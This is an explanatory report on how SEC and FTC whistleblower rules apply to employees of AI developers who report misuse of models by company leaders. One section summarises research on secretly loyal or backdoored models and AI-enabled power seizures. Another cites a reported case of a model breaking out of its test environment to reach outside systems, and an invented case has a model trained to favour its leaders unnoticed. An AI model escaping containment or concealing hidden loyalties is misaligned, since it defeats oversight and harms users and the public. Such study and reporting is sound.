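# Securities and consumer-protection whistleblower programs as routes for AI company employees

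## The agencies, the companies and the misuse an employee might report

Employees in the United States who work for developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and xAI (which makes Grok), can report wrongdoing inside their company to two federal agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the law on selling and trading investments, and it pays for tips. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, but it does not pay for tips.

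The SEC deals mainly with deception of investors, and the FTC with deception of consumers. Neither agency supervises AI as such. A chief executive could seriously misuse a model without telling anyone anything false, so both agencies are an awkward fit for leadership misuse, meaning executives or controlling owners using their company's AI models for unauthorized, unlawful or self-serving ends.

### What the SEC and the FTC police

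The SEC is mainly concerned with investor fraud, which means false or misleading statements, or other deceptive acts, connected with buying or selling securities such as shares. The ban applies to any company that raises money from investors, including a private one. A listed company, whose shares trade on a public exchange, has further duties, chiefly to publish regular reports on its business and risks. The difference has begun to matter for AI developers because Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, both listed their shares in 2026.

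The SEC has already brought modest cases involving AI. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes its charges, since settled, against two investment advisers for "AI washing", or overstating how much a firm uses AI. The charges concerned the advisers' claims and did not require anyone to have misused a model.

The FTC protects both competition and consumers, and most tips about AI products concern consumer protection. Its main power there comes from section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC (2025) sets out separate tests for unfairness and deception in a memo on its own powers. Conduct is deceptive if a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point, meaning one important enough to affect a decision. Conduct is unfair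 if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Conduct can therefore be unfair without misleading anyone, but the injury requirement keeps unfairness from being a general power over corporate misconduct.

The FTC can investigate much more than it can prohibit. It may look into the conduct, practices and management of almost any company whose business affects commerce (banks are among the exceptions), and it can compel documents, testimony and written answers. A tip about a chief executive could therefore start an inquiry. To bring a case, however, the commissioners need "reason to believe" that someone is breaking, or has broken, a law the FTC enforces. Investigations are generally non-public, so the employee who prompted one might hear nothing about it for a long time.

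### Permission, protection and payment

In a whistleblower program, an agency invites insiders to report violations and sets terms for those who do. The terms cover whether an employee may lawfully hand over information, what the law does if the employer retaliates, and whether the agency pays. People new to the subject tend to treat these three separate questions as one.

AI companies bind their staff with confidentiality agreements, which raises the question of whether employees may report misuse. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an open letter of June 2024 in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to SEC staff, whatever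 a contract says. OpenAI whistleblowers invoked the SEC's rules on such agreements in July 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Rule 21F-17 covers only reports to the SEC, so an employee who takes the same documents to a newspaper cannot rely on it.

Protection is a remedy after the event, such as reinstatement or back pay for an employee dismissed for reporting. Congress has tended to write these remedies in response to particular scandals. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud, even if they report it only inside the company. The financial crisis of 2008 led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which protects people who report to the SEC. Sayidali and colleagues point out that there is no single federal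 whistleblower law, and that protection for private-sector workers generally depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees.

Even where a statute applies, an employee may struggle to show why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, and colleagues considering speaking up will notice that.

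Finally, payment means an award. According to the SEC web page *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*, a whistleblower whose original information leads to an enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Because the award is a share of that money, a more dangerous problem does not necessarily bring a larger award, and even an alarming report earns nothing if it does not lead to a securities case.

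The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees from retaliation but would not pay them, as Legal 500 notes. It would also extend the "substantial and specific danger" test to AI companies. This would help employees worried about leadership misuse, because they could warn the government without first identifying a broken law. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

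### Why researchers worry about a company's own leaders

Discussions of AI misuse usually concern outsiders, such as criminals, terrorists or hostile states. A smaller literature examines possible misuse by the people who run the developer. Perhaps the best-known example is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They argue that the leaders of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to themselves, or reserve superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion and cyber offence for their own use, and so gain enough power to seize control of a state. Their proposed remedies include rules against misuse that bind the project itself and audits that look for secret loyalties.

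*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the AI they use internally, makes a related argument about capability. A company that develops ever more advanced systems for its own use may acquire powers that have traditionally belonged to states, including sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states have. According to the primer, power could shift without anyone intending it, for instance if a government came to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. A small group with highly advanced AI might also be able to seize power deliberately without the many conspirators a traditional coup needs, any of whom may refuse to take part.

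*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, argues that executives at frontier companies may face unprecedented temptation or pressure to subvert their own systems when capabilities jump, as they might if AI systems began to improve themselves. It cites a scenario by Kastner titled *How an AI Company CEO Could Quietly Take Over the World*. It also observes that executives face weaker institutional constraints than other insiders do, since senior leaders can often override security controls.

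These arguments are about what leaders could do and do not rest on a documented seizure of power. The point about constraints does not depend on the more dramatic scenarios, which a reader may well think remote. An executive who can override the access controls can do so to stage a coup, help a favoured politician or make a private profit, and the smaller abuses require a much less capable model.

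### Who would see it

Members of the public cannot notice misuse of an unreleased model because they do not use it. Customers use the finished product, and investors read what the company publishes. Outside testing organizations examine the models a developer gives them, but Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has argued that these organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to substitute for government reviewers.

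The government's view is also limited. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to develop a voluntary framework through which developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. Access to a model is different from access to the record of who has used it, so an official who spends a month testing a model learns what it can do but may learn nothing about how the company's chief executive has used it.

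Employees may be the only people outside the leadership who can see how it uses an unreleased model. Engineers who run the servers can see where computing capacity goes, security teams can read access logs, and researchers may notice an unexplained training run. Sayidali and colleagues write that employees see AI's risks first, and Legal 500 calls them the first line of defence. Both argue for stronger whistleblower law, so they have reason to stress the point, but it is hard to name another group that can see as much.

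How much employees can see will vary, and a whistleblower route works only if someone outside the plot knows enough to use it. A leader who can override security controls may be able to keep a project out of the logs or restrict it to a few trusted people. If AI lets a small group do what once took many conspirators, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* argues, it also removes many of the people who might have reported the plan.

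### The missing offence

No federal statute makes it a general offence to misuse an AI model that one's own company has built. Ordinary law still governs what people do with a model. An executive who directs one to break into a rival's network commits a computer crime, as he would if he had hired a hacker, but the offence is the break-in. An employee who discovers dangerous or self-serving conduct that matches no existing offence therefore has a serious concern but no violation to report.

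Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an incident from the summer of 2026, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They imagine an employee who foresaw the danger and reported it to a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee, because the warning would have concerned a risk rather than a violation of a specific statute.

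State law fills only part of the gap. Most state whistleblower laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of legal violations. California's SB 53 does deal with frontier AI, but it protects safety disclosures only above a "catastrophic" threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Because that threshold is measured in casualties and dollars, it suits weapons and accidents but is much harder to apply to a leader who quietly uses a model to gain influence.

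Bills before Congress would add duties for AI developers, but they aim mostly at problems other than leadership misuse. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would make government review of covered models mandatory. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. Those audits might uncover leadership misuse by accident. As reported, neither proposal would create an offence of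 leadership misuse, and neither was law at the start of December 2026.

For now, an employee has to fit the report to a violation the law already recognizes. "Our chief executive is using the model for something he should not" has to become "the company misled its investors about who controls the model" or "the company sold customers something other than what it described". Either of these claims requires a statement or omission, someone it misled, and a reason it mattered to them. The engineer who found the misuse in a log and the lawyers who drafted the company's statements to investors may never have seen each other's documents.

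### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented, and they describe no actual company.

In Case A, which is invented, the chief executive of an AI developer secretly uses an unreleased model, with its safeguards removed, to run a political influence campaign. An employee discovers what the model is doing and who instructed it.

In Case B, which is invented, a developer's leaders train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it favours their interests when it can do so unnoticed. The company then sells the model to customers.

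In Case C, which is invented, the leaders of a developer divert some of its computing capacity to their own private venture. They also use the model's output to trade shares.

Most people would call all three cases abuses of power, and an employee who came across one could easily explain what was wrong with it. But an SEC or FTC lawyer would need to know whether a law against deceiving investors or consumers covers it.

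## Since 2010: how the SEC pays for tips

Congress created the SEC's award program in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, which added section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act (15 U.S.C. § 78u-6). The SEC adopted its first rules for the program in 2011, and they define nearly every condition for an award in technical terms. An employee of an AI developer could therefore give the SEC accurate and useful information and still receive nothing, perhaps only because she first went to a journalist or her company's legal department.

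### From the tip to the payment

A whistleblower begins by submitting Form TCR ("tip, complaint or referral") through the SEC's website, by mail or by fax. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.21F–9 Procedures for submitting original information* (2024) requires her to declare under penalty of perjury that her information is true to the best of her knowledge. If she first contacts the SEC another way, such as by phoning an investigator, she has 30 days to file the form. The SEC must excuse a late form if the record shows unambiguously that she otherwise qualifies and she filed within 30 days of learning about the requirement or hiring a lawyer, whichever came first.

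A whistleblower who wants to withhold her name from the SEC when she submits a tip, and still claim an award later, must act through a lawyer. The lawyer verifies her identity, reviews a form she has signed and files the tip for her. If the SEC suspects that she lied, it can ask for the signed form, and the lawyer must hand it over within seven days. She gives the SEC her name when she claims the award.

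Section 21F also forbids SEC staff to disclose information that could reasonably reveal a whistleblower's identity. However, a defendant in a public proceeding may be entitled to that information, and the SEC may share it with prosecutors and other regulators. At an AI developer, the content of a tip may identify the whistleblower even if the SEC withholds her name. If only four engineers could have seen an executive's unexplained training run, the company will suspect those four once the SEC asks about it.

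SEC staff then decide whether to investigate. A tip "leads to" a successful case if it is specific, credible and timely enough to make them open an investigation, reopen a closed one or pursue new conduct in a current one, and if the resulting case rests at least partly on the conduct in the tip. If the authorities are already investigating that conduct, the tip must contribute significantly to the outcome. The SEC refuses awards when the enforcement staff never received the claimant's information or did not use it, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A whistleblower can therefore be refused an award even if the SEC later brings exactly the case they described.

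When a case produces sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a "Notice of Covered Action" on its website. The whistleblower then has 90 days to claim an award on a separate form, and a late claim fails, so she or her lawyer needs to watch for the notice. Staff evaluate the claims only after every appeal in the enforcement case has ended. They then send each claimant a preliminary determination, which she can contest in writing before the SEC makes its final decision.

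A claimant has 30 days to challenge that decision in a federal appeals court. The court can review a refusal to pay, but not the size of an award within the statutory range of 10% to 30%.

### What the SEC means by its terms

Under the SEC's Rule 21F-2, an individual becomes a whistleblower by giving the agency written information that relates to a possible violation of the securities laws. The violation may be past, ongoing or about to happen, so an employee who sees a false statement in a draft prospectus can report it before investors read it. She does not have to prove the violation, but the conduct she reports must be something that may break a securities law.

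"Reasonable belief" matters mainly for protection against retaliation. To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that her information relates to a possible violation, and she must give it to the SEC in writing before the retaliation. When the SEC adopted the rules in 2011, it said that the belief must be genuine and one that a similarly placed employee might reasonably hold. An employee who makes an honest and reasonable mistake can therefore be protected but receive no award, since the SEC pays only when it wins a case.

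Under Rule 21F-4 (*§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations), a tip is voluntary if the whistleblower sends it before investigators ask her or her representative, such as a lawyer, about its subject. The rule covers questions from the SEC and other investigating bodies, including Congress, federal agencies and state attorneys general. A tip sent after such a question is too late, even if she was free to refuse an answer. A letter from a congressional committee to her employer does not count as a question to her.

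Original information has to come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis, and the SEC must not already have it from someone else. What an engineer sees in a log or hears in a meeting counts as her own knowledge. Analysis can start from public material if it reveals something the public does not generally know. For example, an outside researcher might qualify by using a model's behaviour to show that the company's published account of its training could not be true. Information does not qualify if a US court determines that the whistleblower obtained it by criminal means, so an engineer who breaks into a restricted system to confirm a suspicion risks losing her award as well as going to prison.

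If an employee reports inside the company first and sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats it as having arrived on the date of the internal report. The employee can also get credit for what the company finds in its own investigation and passes on to the SEC. The SEC does not require an internal report, though it may pay a higher percentage to someone who made one.

### Officers, lawyers and compliance staff

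The SEC limits when people whose job is to receive or investigate reports of wrongdoing can collect awards, since the prospect of money might tempt them to bypass the company's own procedures. Officers and directors generally cannot claim awards for misconduct that another person reported to them, or that they learned about through the company's system for handling violations. An officer who witnesses the misconduct herself may be able to claim. Employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit normally cannot claim awards based on what they learn in those roles, nor can outside firms that the company hires to investigate.

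Lawyers face tighter limits. They generally cannot base a claim on privileged communications or on information from representing a client, unless professional conduct rules allow them to disclose it. According to Law360's *D.C. Circuit* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay an in-house lawyer whose tip led to action against his company and some executives. The judges held that the tip did not serve his client's interests.

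The eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms* also excludes people such as Justice Department employees, foreign officials and close relatives of SEC staff. A person convicted of a crime related to the case cannot collect either. Lesser involvement does not automatically rule out an award, so an engineer who ran a job on an executive's orders before she understood its purpose could still qualify. In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

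For officers, compliance staff and outside investigators, though not for lawyers relying on privileged material, Rule 21F-4 provides three ways around the restriction:

- The whistleblower reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial injury to the finances or property of the company or its investors.
- She reasonably believes that the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation.
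- At least 120 days have passed since she told her supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. If they already knew, the period runs from the day she learned of the matter.

This waiting period makes it hard for compliance officers to benefit from the 120-day rule for internal reports. An ordinary employee keeps the date of her internal report if she goes to the SEC within 120 days, but a compliance officer who relies on the waiting period must wait at least 120 days. The compliance officer will therefore usually lose the earlier date, and a colleague may reach the SEC before her.

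Rule 21F-4 has no category for AI safety staff, so how it treats an employee depends largely on what she does. A researcher who tests whether a model can help to make a weapon is studying a product, which is hard to call compliance work. Someone who reviews access logs for breaches of company policy, or investigates colleagues' reports of misuse, is much closer to doing compliance work. She would be wise to consult a lawyer before she raises a concern with anyone at the company, because her status under the rule affects when she should go to the SEC.

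The exceptions also look weaker when the suspect is the chief executive. The first concerns financial injury, and an influence campaign that damages an election may do no obvious harm to shareholders until someone exposes it. The waiting period can begin with a report to a legal officer who answers to the suspect. The second exception would probably apply if the executive started deleting logs, provided the employee could tell he was doing it. An employee who does not qualify for an award can still be protected against retaliation, because Rule 21F-2 expressly does not require her to meet the award conditions for that protection.

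### What an award would come to

Suppose an employee of an AI developer reports that its executives misled investors, and a court orders the executives to pay $20 million. Of this, $14 million is disgorgement (repayment of profits from the wrongdoing) with interest, and $6 million is a penalty. The SEC collects $15 million. The award must be between $1.5 million and $4.5 million, because the range of 10 to 30 percent applies to the money collected.

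She would have a good chance of the higher figure. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed it should pay the full 30% when it expects the maximum award to be $5 million or less. The presumption does not apply if the whistleblower was culpable, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's compliance system. The SEC can also depart from it for other reasons, for example if she gave little help. The range applies to the combined award for everyone whose information led to the case, so two employees who contributed equally might receive $2.25 million each.

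| Invented case | Ordered | Collected | Lowest total award | Highest total award |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium-sized case | $20 million | $15 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Large case | $200 million | $200 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Defendants cannot pay | $20 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sanctions too small | $900,000 | $900,000 | No award | No award |

In the large case, the SEC would choose a percentage by weighing the significance of the information, the whistleblower's help to investigators and the value of the case to law enforcement. It cannot reduce the percentage merely because the award would be large. A whistleblower can also be granted an award and receive no money, as in the third row. On September 30, 2025, the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had identified witnesses and documents and saved its staff considerable time, but it paid nothing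 because it had collected nothing.

The last row shows that sanctions of exactly $1 million bring no award, while sanctions one dollar higher bring at least $100,000 if the SEC collects them in full. Small sanctions are common enough for this threshold to matter. The National Law Review describes a private credit adviser that settled with the SEC in fiscal 2026 for a $900,000 penalty after repaying its funds more than $5 million. If that penalty was the only sanction, a whistleblower behind the case would have received no award.

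The SEC can count separate cases together if they arise from the same core of facts, so a second order for $200,000 would bring the total for the employee in the last row above the $1 million threshold. A large fine in a related criminal prosecution would not help, because the SEC pays for such "related actions" only when its own case has passed $1 million. The rule names the banking agencies, but not the FTC, among the financial regulators whose cases can qualify as related actions.

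Awards do not ordinarily reduce what victims recover, because they come from the Investor Protection Fund, which the SEC fills with sanctions it does not distribute to victims. The fund held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. The supply of future sanctions looked less certain until June 2026, when the Supreme Court considered whether the SEC must identify victims before it collects wrongdoers' gains, a remedy called disgorgement. Law360's *SEC Disgorgement Powers Stay Intact After High Court Fight* reports that the justices declined to impose that limit. Disgorgement and interest made up more than two-thirds of the money the SEC won in fiscal 2026, so the limit could have shrunk many awards.

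### Whistleblowers who told someone else first

In 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled at least three times against claimants who had reported elsewhere before going to the SEC, although one of them won a second chance. The most troubling case for a conscientious employee is *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a short unpublished judgment of May 8. Doe had complained to her company about misconduct. The company passed her allegations to the government, and the SEC investigated and recovered a penalty. Doe then sent the SEC her information and asked for an award, arguing that her complaint had led to the investigation and the penalty.

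The SEC refused because Doe had not given it the information within 120 days of her internal complaint, or at any time before the case ended. The judges upheld the refusal. They noted that section 21F defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, and that earlier claimants who won exemptions had all provided information before the enforcement action. Doe also argued that the SEC's rule was narrower than the statute, and that she had not known she needed to file. The judges did not consider these arguments because she had not raised them with the SEC first. A later claimant who objects in time might still get a ruling on whether the rule is too narrow.

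The other spring decision concerned a man who had gone to the press. The SEC opened an investigation into a large company after reading news reports that relied on his information. A congressional committee contacted him within days, and SEC staff approached him some months later. He cooperated at first but filed the official form more than eleven months after the SEC's first contact. The SEC agreed that his original information had led to a successful case but denied him an award in March 2023 because he had not come forward voluntarily.

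Judge Rogers (2026), in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, upheld that part of the decision in an opinion issued in April and reissued on May 1. Doe had argued that because the law lets a source of news reports provide original information, a disclosure to the press must also count as voluntary. Rogers replied that the two requirements have different purposes, since originality concerns where information comes from and voluntariness concerns how it reaches the SEC. She also rejected his free-speech objection. A whistleblower may talk to reporters without losing an award, as long as she goes to the SEC or another listed authority before investigators come to her.

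Doe did win on a smaller point. The court ordered the SEC to reconsider whether to exempt him from the voluntariness rule, because the SEC had refused in a footnote that merely restated the aims of the law. The court did not address one of his better arguments, that "voluntarily" ordinarily means "of one's own free will" and so a person can voluntarily answer a request, because he had not made it to the SEC. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, called this perhaps the most interesting part of the decision, since courts now have more freedom to reject an agency's reading of a statute. In August Doe asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review of the D.C. Circuit's decision.

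The September case followed the same pattern. *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* (Corso, 2026) reports that a man told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but took the information to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way. The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC's Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC* argues for people in this position in a case before another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. The group has a point about incentives, since press reports can start successful cases. For now, however, an AI employee is safer filing with the SEC before talking to a reporter, or at the same time.

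### More award money, fewer cases

The SEC granted more whistleblower award money in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, even though it brought its fewest cases in decades. The figures below come from the National Law Review.

| Fiscal year | Enforcement actions | Tips from whistleblowers | Awards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 784 | 18,000 | about $600 million |
| 2024 | 583 | 24,000 | $255 million |
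| 2025 | 456 | 27,000 | about $60 million |
| 2026 | 348 | 26,000 | about $158 million |

Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) gives the same totals for the last two years and adds that the awards went to 65 people in 2026, up from 48 in 2025. One large award can distort a year's total. In May 2023 the SEC announced an award of nearly $279 million to a single whistleblower, close to half of that year's total. Figures for shorter periods mislead even more. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC refused all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of fiscal 2026, a year in which awards rose sharply overall.

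Awards lag behind cases because of the SEC's procedure. The SEC investigates, wins or settles the case, posts its notice and waits 90 days for claims. If a defendant appeals, that delays the claims further. John Doe's dispute took another three years after the SEC refused him. Payment can come later than the award. The Investor Protection Fund paid whistleblowers about $170 million in fiscal 2025, when the SEC granted only about $60 million in new awards. The rest went to awards from earlier years.

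The 2026 awards therefore mostly reflect cases from years when the SEC was busier. For anyone reporting now, the money coming in is a better guide. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, and a court deemed $235 million of that satisfied by a separate case. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case that year and the SEC had collected every dollar, awards of 30% would total about $330 million. The real sum will almost certainly be much smaller, although related actions by other authorities could add to it.

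The mix of cases is also discouraging for employees of AI developers. Less than 7% of the SEC's 235 stand-alone actions in 2026, or at most 16 cases, were against public companies or their subsidiaries, according to Cornerstone Research figures cited by Legal 500. The SEC also has fewer people to investigate a complicated tip. It lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. It opened an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics in fiscal 2026, but that office mainly uses AI to find securities fraud.

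Tip totals are a poor guide to how many insiders come forward. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding theirs, the number of tips rose from roughly 10,000 to 15,000, a much larger increase than the full totals show. Only 11% of the 2025 tips concerned corporate disclosures and finances, the category closest to a complaint that an AI developer misled its investors. Jarvis (2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers say AI is now producing a surge of tips, some of which may eventually become strong cases. In the meantime, an engineer's well-documented report has to compete with all the others for attention.

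Most claims for awards fail. In fiscal 2025 the SEC issued final orders denying awards to 275 people and gave awards to 48. Many claimants have little connection with the case for which they seek money, so the overall success rate of about one in seven is a poor guide to the odds for an insider with a good tip. The SEC permanently barred five people that year for repeated frivolous claims.

### Whether paying for information works

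Evidence that insiders help expose fraud predates the SEC program. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where the False Claims Act lets private people sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the proceeds, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

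That difference suggests that money matters but does not prove it. Health-care workers may see more of the relevant evidence, and the study was limited to frauds that someone had exposed. The study also shows why employees might need paying, since in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower alleged that the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities.

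*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested the effect of money more directly by comparing False Claims Act lawsuits under stronger and weaker financial incentives. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the lawsuits, and more of them ended in settlements. This suggests that at least some of the additional claims were good ones, not weak claims driven by greed.

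Rewards may also discourage fraud before anyone reports it. Dodd-Frank changed less for companies that already faced similar state laws because state pension funds had invested in them. Berger and Lee (2022) used these companies as a comparison group in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* and estimated that the new program reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at the more affected companies by 12% to 22% relative to the others. This is probably the best evidence for the SEC program in particular, but it depends on fraud otherwise following similar trends in both groups and on statistical measures of a crime that companies try to hide.

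*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates how much fraud companies hide. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under unusually close scrutiny, which the study used to estimate that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light. If so, studies of known cases describe a minority of frauds, and perhaps the less carefully hidden ones.

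In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), law professor Alexander Platt examined who benefits from the awards. Using records he obtained through freedom-of-information requests, he found that specialist lawyers, some of them former SEC officials, play a large part in the program. They help decide which tips get serious attention by choosing which clients to take. An AI engineer with a strong but unfamiliar complaint may therefore have to persuade a private lawyer, usually working for a share of the award, before she can persuade the SEC.

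Given this research, it is reasonable to expect that awards would bring forward some AI employees who know of investor fraud. The research is a much weaker guide to leadership misuse. Accounting fraud leaves traces in financial statements, and False Claims Act cases concern government money that someone can count and recover. A chief executive who uses a model to gain political influence may leave no trace in the financial statements and take no government money. The comparison with the False Claims Act is also imperfect because a whistleblower under that law can often continue the lawsuit if the government declines to join, whereas an SEC whistleblower depends on the agency to bring the case.

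Employees' motives may differ as well. *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) reports an experiment with more than 2,000 employees in which rewards mattered less, and could discourage reporting, when people considered the misconduct morally outrageous. Many AI safety researchers would presumably have strong moral reasons to report a leader who was trying to seize power, so an offer of money might add little. Some also own shares in their employer that could lose more value after a scandal than an award would cover. None of these studies measured what such people would do.

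## 2011 to 2026: the rule against silencing agreements

The SEC wrote Rule 21F-17 to stop companies from using contract terms that discourage employees from sending it tips. An employee who has waived her right to a whistleblower award has less reason to contact the SEC, and one who has promised silence may think she can't. Employers often put such terms in exit agreements, which people sign when they leave a job, often in return for severance pay or to keep shares. The rule took effect on August 12, 2011, but the SEC's list of cases under it starts only in 2015.

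### What the words cover

Under the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, no person may "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about "a possible securities law violation". The rule's one example of a forbidden action is enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such communications.

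The words "no person" cover more than employers. The SEC has charged a broker who agreed to return a customer's money but made her promise not to discuss the matter with the agency. An AI developer's chief executive could personally break the rule, as could an investor or business partner with no power to fire anyone.

"Any action to impede" includes conduct and company documents as well as contracts. Staff of the SEC's whistleblower office warn in *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) that a code of conduct, a compliance manual or training material can break the rule. They also cite a company president who threatened to fire employees for talking to the SEC. Such a threat can break the rule even if it fails, so an employee who ignored it and went to the SEC could report the threat too.

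"Communicating directly with the Commission staff" means an employee does not have to go through anyone else. The SEC has charged several companies, including the security firm Brink's, with making people notify the company or get its approval before contacting the agency. Under the rule's second paragraph, SEC staff do not need the consent of a company's lawyers to talk to an employee who has approached them.

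As with any tip, an employee does not need proof to report a "possible securities law violation." Because the rule covers only securities law, an AI developer can still require its staff to keep model weights and training methods secret, provided it leaves them free to report possible securities violations to the SEC. The rule also exempts some confidentiality agreements connected with representing a client, so a developer's lawyers may have to keep confidential some information that its engineers could report.

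### From KBR to Foot Locker

The earliest case on the SEC's list is *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015). When KBR, a government contractor based in Houston, investigated employees' complaints, it had witnesses sign a confidentiality statement before their interviews. The SEC objected that the statement barred them from discussing the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department". A witness who broke this rule could lose her job. KBR paid $130,000, rewrote the statement and agreed to try to contact the US employees who had signed it since August 2011. An AI developer could easily use a similar form when questioning its engineers about an executive's use of a model.

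In 2016 the SEC began charging companies over award waivers, clauses in which employees give up any whistleblower award. BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager, paid $340,000 over such waivers in January 2017, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Protects Access to Whistleblower Rewards*.

Private companies can also break the rule in this way. In September 2023 the SEC penalized Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska, $225,000. From February 2020 to March 2023, Monolith had required some departing employees to waive whistleblower awards (SEC, 2023). Whistleblower Network News reported that 22 people had signed and described the case as the first against a private company over such agreements. CFO Dive quoted an SEC regional director's warning that private and public companies must not use separation agreements to discourage people from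 contacting the agency. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that has never listed its shares.

In January 2024 the SEC extended its enforcement from agreements with employees to agreements with customers. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over release agreements it had asked retail clients to sign when it settled with them. The agreements allowed clients to answer the SEC's questions but not to contact the agency on their own initiative. Haynes Boone warned in *SEC Expands Enforcement of Whistleblower Impeding Rule to Confidentiality Agreements* that similar terms were routine across the financial industry.

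On September 9, 2024, the SEC announced settlements with seven listed companies: Acadia Healthcare, a.k.a. Brands, AppFolio, IDEX, LSB Industries, Smart for Life and TransUnion. All had used agreements in which employees gave up whistleblower awards. The penalties totaled just over $3 million and ranged from $19,500 for Smart for Life to about $1.4 million for Acadia.

The investment firm Two Sigma, which settled in January 2025, had required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Anyone who had already gone to the SEC had to either lie or reveal the complaint. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties, but the case was mainly about its failure to fix known weaknesses in its investment models.

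The retailer Foot Locker settled on May 22, 2026, reportedly in the first case under the rule since Paul Atkins became SEC chairman more than a year earlier. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 departing employees, some of them senior executives, waived whistleblower awards in return for severance pay between July 2020 and June 2024. Foot Locker had begun removing the clause before the SEC contacted it, but missed some of its templates. It paid $148,000, or $1,000 for each agreement according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026).

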